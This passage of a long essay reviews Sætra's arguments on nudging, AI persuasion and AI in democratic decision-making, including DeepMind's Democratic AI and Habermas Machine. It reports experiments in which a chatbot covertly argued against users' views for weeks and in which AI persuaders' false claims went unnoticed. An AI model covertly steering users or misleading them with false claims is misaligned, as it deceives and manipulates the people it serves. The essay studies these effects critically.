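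The definition of subversion is too broad. It covers techniques that the target cannot reasonably be expected to understand, which could include pricing an item at 9.99, since few shoppers could explain why this works on them. Sætra and Mills expect people to make a reasonable effort to notice such influence but do not say how much effort is reasonable.

Sætra and Mills have a better answer to Yeung's point about disclosure. In one hospital experiment, patients who learned that they were being nudged still went along with the nudge. Sætra and Mills suggest that the patients may have trusted their doctor. They argue that real transparency would also reveal which bias a nudge exploits, who chose it and why.

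*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports the demand for fuller disclosure. In its experiment on 60 British policy issues, some participants first saw a card showing the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, whereas a label had only a small effect.

### How strong is the influence?

Ordinary nudges have modest effects. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic papers with those that American government "nudge units" had tried on a large scale. The nudges in academic papers changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those tried by the nudge units changed it by 1.4.

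Conversation with an AI system can do much more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated a political position, a charity or both. The AI systems changed political attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI systems also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

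The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, they only tied with the coached debaters. The effects also faded, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

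These experiments measured the effects of sitting down for a conversation designed to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what Sætra fears. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

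The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when economic policy came up, so the small effect may partly reflect how seldom people discuss that subject with a chatbot. It also relied on arguments, whereas a nudge might have exploited a person's known weakness. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that hidden influence over a long period must be powerful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies have occurred outside those studies.

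The covert chatbot is also hard to place in Sætra and Mills's table. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that process. The chatbot gave reasons but hid its purpose. Sætra and Mills link open intentions to rational persuasion and concealed ones to subversion, so their table has no row for a persuader that gives good arguments but conceals its intentions.

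### Influence and the power to influence

The strength of such influence is a separate question from whether the power to exert it makes people less free. Sætra and Mills define subversion of the will as a *successful* attempt, so a chatbot that fails to influence Ida has not subverted her will. Their argument from negative liberty therefore depends on the size of the effects, and the covert experiment weakens it. The 21-point shift does not strengthen their case, because it came from open argument without lies, which they accept as rational persuasion.

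An argument from non-domination must show that someone has the power to interfere, even if they have never used it. If honest argument is not interference, a company does not dominate people merely because its chatbot argues well, but it might dominate them if it could deceive them at will. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

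They also point out that companies supplying persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems argue for. Together, these findings support the republican complaint better than the covert experiment supports the claim about negative liberty. A company that can use a very persuasive system to give false information to people who can't tell it is false has a power that someone else should control, even if the company has never used it.

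### The three threats together

Data collection, nudging and curation can strengthen one another. According to Yeung, each response to a hypernudge changes what the person sees next, gives the company data for other uses and helps it predict how everyone else will respond.

Suppose the news app has recorded that Ida opens it late at night and lingers on posts her friends have approved. A campaign against the wind farm pays to reach people like her. At half past eleven the app shows her a petition with three friends' names on it, and she signs. Surveillance revealed when to reach her and that her friends' approval could sway her, and the nudge used both to get her signature. Because she signed, the app then shows her more posts against the wind farm and suggests other people who signed. In his book, Sætra stresses that algorithms curate people as well as information.

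Curation is often itself a nudge. Yeung notes that search engine users could look through hundreds of thousands of results but seldom go beyond the first page or two, so the order of the results largely determines what they read.

Surveillance can also work against the other two. If Ida knows about the tracking, she may behave more conventionally, and the app will build a profile of someone more conventional than she is. Its suggestions may then push her further towards conformity, but the company will also have a less accurate profile to nudge her with.

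A feedback loop also doesn't have to grow without limit. Suppose the first nudge moves Ida's opinion by 1 point, and each later round moves it by a fraction r of the round before. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. If r is 0.5, she moves 2 points; if it is 0.9, she moves 10. The experiment on X's algorithm suggests that r is above zero, since users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm after it was switched off. But there is no good estimate of r, and the claim that the three threats are much worse in combination depends on how large it is.

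## From individual liberty to democratic self-government (2020 to 2026)

Since 2020 Sætra has written more and more about how people make decisions together, such as whether a town should build a wind farm, and about what happens when AI systems take over part of that work. His starting position might surprise readers of his work on liberty.

### A defence of rule by AI

Technocracy is rule by experts or technical systems rather than by citizens. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) concludes that the main political objections to letting AI systems make policy do not rule it out. He declines to assume that democracy is good, because anything that challenged it would then be bad by definition. He thinks its defenders should have to show why it is good.

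The argument has three premises: politics should settle a society's fundamental values and judge policies by them; society should adopt the policies that serve those values best; and AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas, including engineering and economics. Sætra did not believe that the AI of 2020 could do this on the scale he described, and wrote that readers might treat the article as "null and void" until some system could.

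To set aside engineering questions, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. It outperforms human experts in rigorous tests and has made no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He considers five objections to using it.

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need politics in order to flourish | Few people take part now, and debates about basic values would be easier to join than debates about policy |
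| A government without participation is not legitimate | Citizens would still choose the values, and could help to design the algorithms |
| Machines are not moral, so they should not make decisions that affect people's lives | This would also rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
| Nobody can understand the decisions | Politicians do not follow their experts' reasoning either, and people can judge the results |
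| Nobody is accountable | The law could hold the producers or a human council responsible |

Sætra approves of putting AI in power only if people keep control of society's goals, supervise the system and have a backup in case it fails. He points out that many models trained on normal behaviour ran into trouble during the Covid-19 pandemic. He also concedes that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power, and that most of them want to maximise profit. He would use a black box made by God, but he thinks one made by a company needs close supervision.

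The weak point is the division of labour between citizens who choose values and a machine that finds policies. Suppose the wind farm would bring Ida's town 10 units of income and destroy 6 units of landscape. If the residents value a unit of each equally, the net benefit is 10 − 6 = 4, and the box recommends building. If they value landscape twice as much, it is 10 − 12 = −2, and the box recommends leaving the ridge alone. Few residents could say in advance how much weight they give the landscape, because they would discover it by arguing about this ridge and this school.

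Sætra later came to hold much the same view. In the Pondering AI interview, he said that people keep re-establishing a society's goals through the "messy process of democracy", so those goals are not a predetermined target for a system to pursue. This is a stronger objection to the 2020 argument than any of the five he considered at the time.

The article also sets aside the loss of freedom, which is a large omission given Sætra's other work. On the republican view, a council that can switch off the box protects the residents only if the residents can control the council.

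Sætra was still making the argument in June 2022, when he presented it at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. His aim, according to a University of Oslo lecture description, was to show that people who think human involvement in politics is important may need new and stronger defences of it.

### Democratic AI

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system to divide money in a way that people would vote for. Their game is a version of the shared-pot experiments that Fairfield and Engel discuss, but a "referee" decides how to divide the common fund. It has four players and ten rounds, and the fund grows by 60 per cent. One player always starts a round with 10 coins, and in the unequal versions the other three start with fewer.

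The researchers compared their system with three familiar rules. If the rich player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the three poor players have 2 each and give everything, the fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

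The rich player gave 5 coins, so two of these rules leave that player with a loss and a reason to give less next time, which would shrink the fund for everyone. Equal shares also give the poor players a reason to contribute less, because each coin they put in returns only 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 coins to them.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how real people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins.

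Real players then tried this rule and a rival before choosing between them by vote. It won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. When inequality was greatest, however, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 63.3 per cent of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

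Koster and colleagues warned that such a method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They added, citing Sætra's 2020 article, that their results did not support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. Sætra soon criticised them for claiming too much.

### What the word "democracy" requires

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) describe Democratic AI as experimental economics combined with machine learning. They object to the name because democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy, and they draw on several theories to show what is missing.

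The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition in which voters choose leaders, who then govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl stressed the many organisations through which different groups make themselves heard. Deliberative democracy, which owes much to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the view that legitimate decisions come from citizens reasoning with one another, and not from counting votes alone. Citizens' preferences may change as they talk, and a program that only adds up existing preferences cannot account for this. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe criticises Habermas for neglecting conflict, emotion and identity, and argues that politics cannot and should not reconcile every tension.

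The criticism is most convincing on deliberation, because Koster's players voted on rules they had experienced but never discussed what would be fair. It is less convincing on Schumpeter, since two referees competed for votes and the result affected which one ran the final rounds. The game still fell short of majority rule, because a referee with one vote out of four had a one-in-four chance of running those rounds.

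Sætra and colleagues also criticise two projects he had used in 2020 to support AI technocracy. One is the AI Economist, which designs tax policies in a simulation. The other is WeBuildAI, in which people helped to design an algorithm for distributing donated food. He then thought WeBuildAI pointed towards "massive popular participation". Two years later, he and his co-authors wrote that participatory coding without something like deliberation would be a "hollow form of democratization". Sætra now thought participation required people to reason with each other rather than only tell a program what they prefer.

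They worry that people who accept the label "democratic" too easily may also accept AI in more and more political decisions without much debate. The companies with the data, computing power and expertise could then become so powerful that "oligarchic" would describe the system better.

### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, another team led by Google DeepMind researchers studied deliberation directly. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system the team built and tested in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

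In a typical session, five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and the program counts these predictions as votes. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The program uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

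Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of people on each side, so a group split three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In one set of groups, the share in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. Views did converge in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI.

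Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the statements did not simply reflect the majority view. The researchers also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts.

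### Agreement without meeting

Sætra accepted these findings as statistically sound but denied that the process was deliberation. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, he asked readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by communicating only with the machine. They might all endorse the same statement without learning to trust, respect or understand one another. Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement and agreement, but not whether participants' attitudes towards each other changed.

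In his July 2024 essay for The Loop, Sætra had argued that such a process lacks the curiosity that arises when citizens meet, "get puzzled by each other's quirks and preferences" and try to understand. For example, Ida might approve a fair summary of the town's views on the wind farm without learning that her neighbour supports the wind farm because his daughter attends the threatened school.

But his own argument about perceived opinion gives a reason to favor the machine. Ida deleted her comment because she imagined how the group would reply. She might have said what she thought in a private submission, and the resulting statement could have shown her that the town was divided. A public meeting might have put her under the same pressure that silenced her before.

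*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* is the best reply to Sætra, whom it cites. It concedes that people who never meet may not develop trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that without mutual trust a policy could be harder to carry out. But it treats the need for these qualities as an empirical question, whose answer may depend on whether the aim is to reconcile enemies or to agree on a text. It also reports that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often said they had learned about other viewpoints, which partly answers Sætra's complaint about understanding.

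The existing experiments cannot settle the matter, because Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators who also worked from written opinions, not with a group of people talking to one another.

The other part of the reply is that a citizens' assembly may do its members a great deal of good, but its decisions affect many people outside it. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that equality, mass participation and serious deliberation are hard to achieve together. AI might ease this conflict. For example, 1,000 residents could form 100 groups of ten. AI would find common ground within each group, then among the groups in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. However, Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, and statements for a thousand people might be bland or based on opinions that nobody expressed.

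The scale of such a system is a good reason to use it alongside assemblies, but Sætra's objection still stands, because participants in separate pods do not meet, however many there are. A better answer is software that helps people talk to each other. Stanford researchers have built a platform that moderates online discussions automatically, and participants rated its discussions about as highly as those with human moderators. The platform fits the principle in Sætra's 2024 essay that AI should "facilitate deliberation, not replace it".

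Sætra also fears that the Habermas Machine could become a "consensus machine", whose apparent neutrality discourages people from questioning its statements. HennyGe Wichers extended this criticism in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026). Wichers argues that building a system to maximise agreement settles in advance whether agreement is the goal, and notes that the researchers, not the participants, chose the questions. The first point is a little too strong, since Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can report a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. But the participants could not change the agenda.

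Wichers prefers the approach of Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won 11 seats in the 2026 lower house election. Before the election, its chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party decided which concerns to represent, and voters could reject its choices. But the party's published code included a list of blocked terms that limited what the chatbot would discuss, and users had not chosen these limits either.

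### Saving democracy from AI

Sætra brought these concerns to a wider public in *How to Save Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in Norwegian as *Hvordan redde demokratiet fra kunstig intelligens*. According to its publisher, Cappelen Damm, the book argues that AI is about to turn democracy into something else entirely. Tom Hetland of the newspaper *Stavanger Aftenblad* found it important and well written, while Varg Lukas Folkman of the business daily *Dagens Næringsliv* called it important, interesting and uneven.

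In the Pondering AI interview about the book, Sætra said that citizens need to be able to take in complex information, work out what matters in it, and make an argument that another person can respond to. People who leave these tasks to a chatbot get less practice and, he believes, become worse at them. He also suspects a chatbot that always praises its users and never needs anything from them will make other people seem tiresome.

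This is Mill's idea that judgement grows only with use, applied to reading and arguing. Sætra cited no evidence for it in the interview, but there is some from a related field. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it than those who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The result may not carry over from mathematics exercises to political arguments, and the effect of a chatbot depends heavily on what it replaces. Ida loses practice if she reads a summary instead of the council's report, but she gains information if she would otherwise have read nothing.

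Sætra also worries that AI will lead people to see themselves as the state's customers. Customers judge a service and demand what they are owed, but citizens also have a duty to take part. He grants that government chatbots can be efficient. But the community has delegated its tasks to human officials, and someone who deals only with a chatbot may not know whom to hold responsible. He thinks slow and frustrating local politics is valuable because people learn through it what their neighbours want. In 2020 he had suggested that citizens could judge an AI technocrat by its results, as customers judge a service.

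Sætra also worries about "digital twins", AI systems that would represent individuals in political decisions. Supporters call this direct democracy on a large scale. He accepts that it might represent more people, but its designers would have to translate political opinions into numbers, which would give them many opportunities to manipulate the outcome.

### Dependence and remedies

Sætra said that European workplaces run almost entirely on American services. He is therefore interested in digital sovereignty, a state's or region's control over the digital systems it depends on. He compared this to Norwegian concerns about Chinese electric buses, which cities would need in an evacuation but a manufacturer might be able to switch off remotely.

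He also mentioned Microsoft blocking the email accounts of the International Criminal Court, but this is disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, but Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. On the republican view, a company or government that could cut off a court at will already has too much power over it, so the dispute matters less than it seems.

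Europe could build its own services or regulate foreign ones more strictly, for example by requiring data to stay in Europe. European ownership alone would not help Ida much, because a Norwegian company could rank her news and time its notifications just as an American one does.

Sætra wants schools and universities to teach technology together with the humanities and social sciences, so that engineers and people who study society can understand one another. He also supports three European Union laws: the AI Act, which regulates risky systems; the Digital Services Act, which covers content moderation and advertising transparency; and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of dominant companies. He sees education and regulation as complementary, since responsible developers can compete only if the rules reward responsible development.

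These laws address corporate power far more than the loss of skills. None would stop people from letting a chatbot read and argue for them, which leaves that problem mainly to education. Sætra said little in the interview about how schools should keep students practising those skills.

He was already disappointed that the EU had begun to retreat from regulation for the sake of growth. Two months after the interview, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

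His remaining remedy is to protect news media with editors, which investigate those in power and help people make sense of events. Social media have taken much of their advertising, and chatbots now give readers less reason to visit them. Sætra favours making large technology companies share revenue with independent journalism and cites Canada as a model. Google agreed to pay Canadian news organisations 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta avoided paying by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023.
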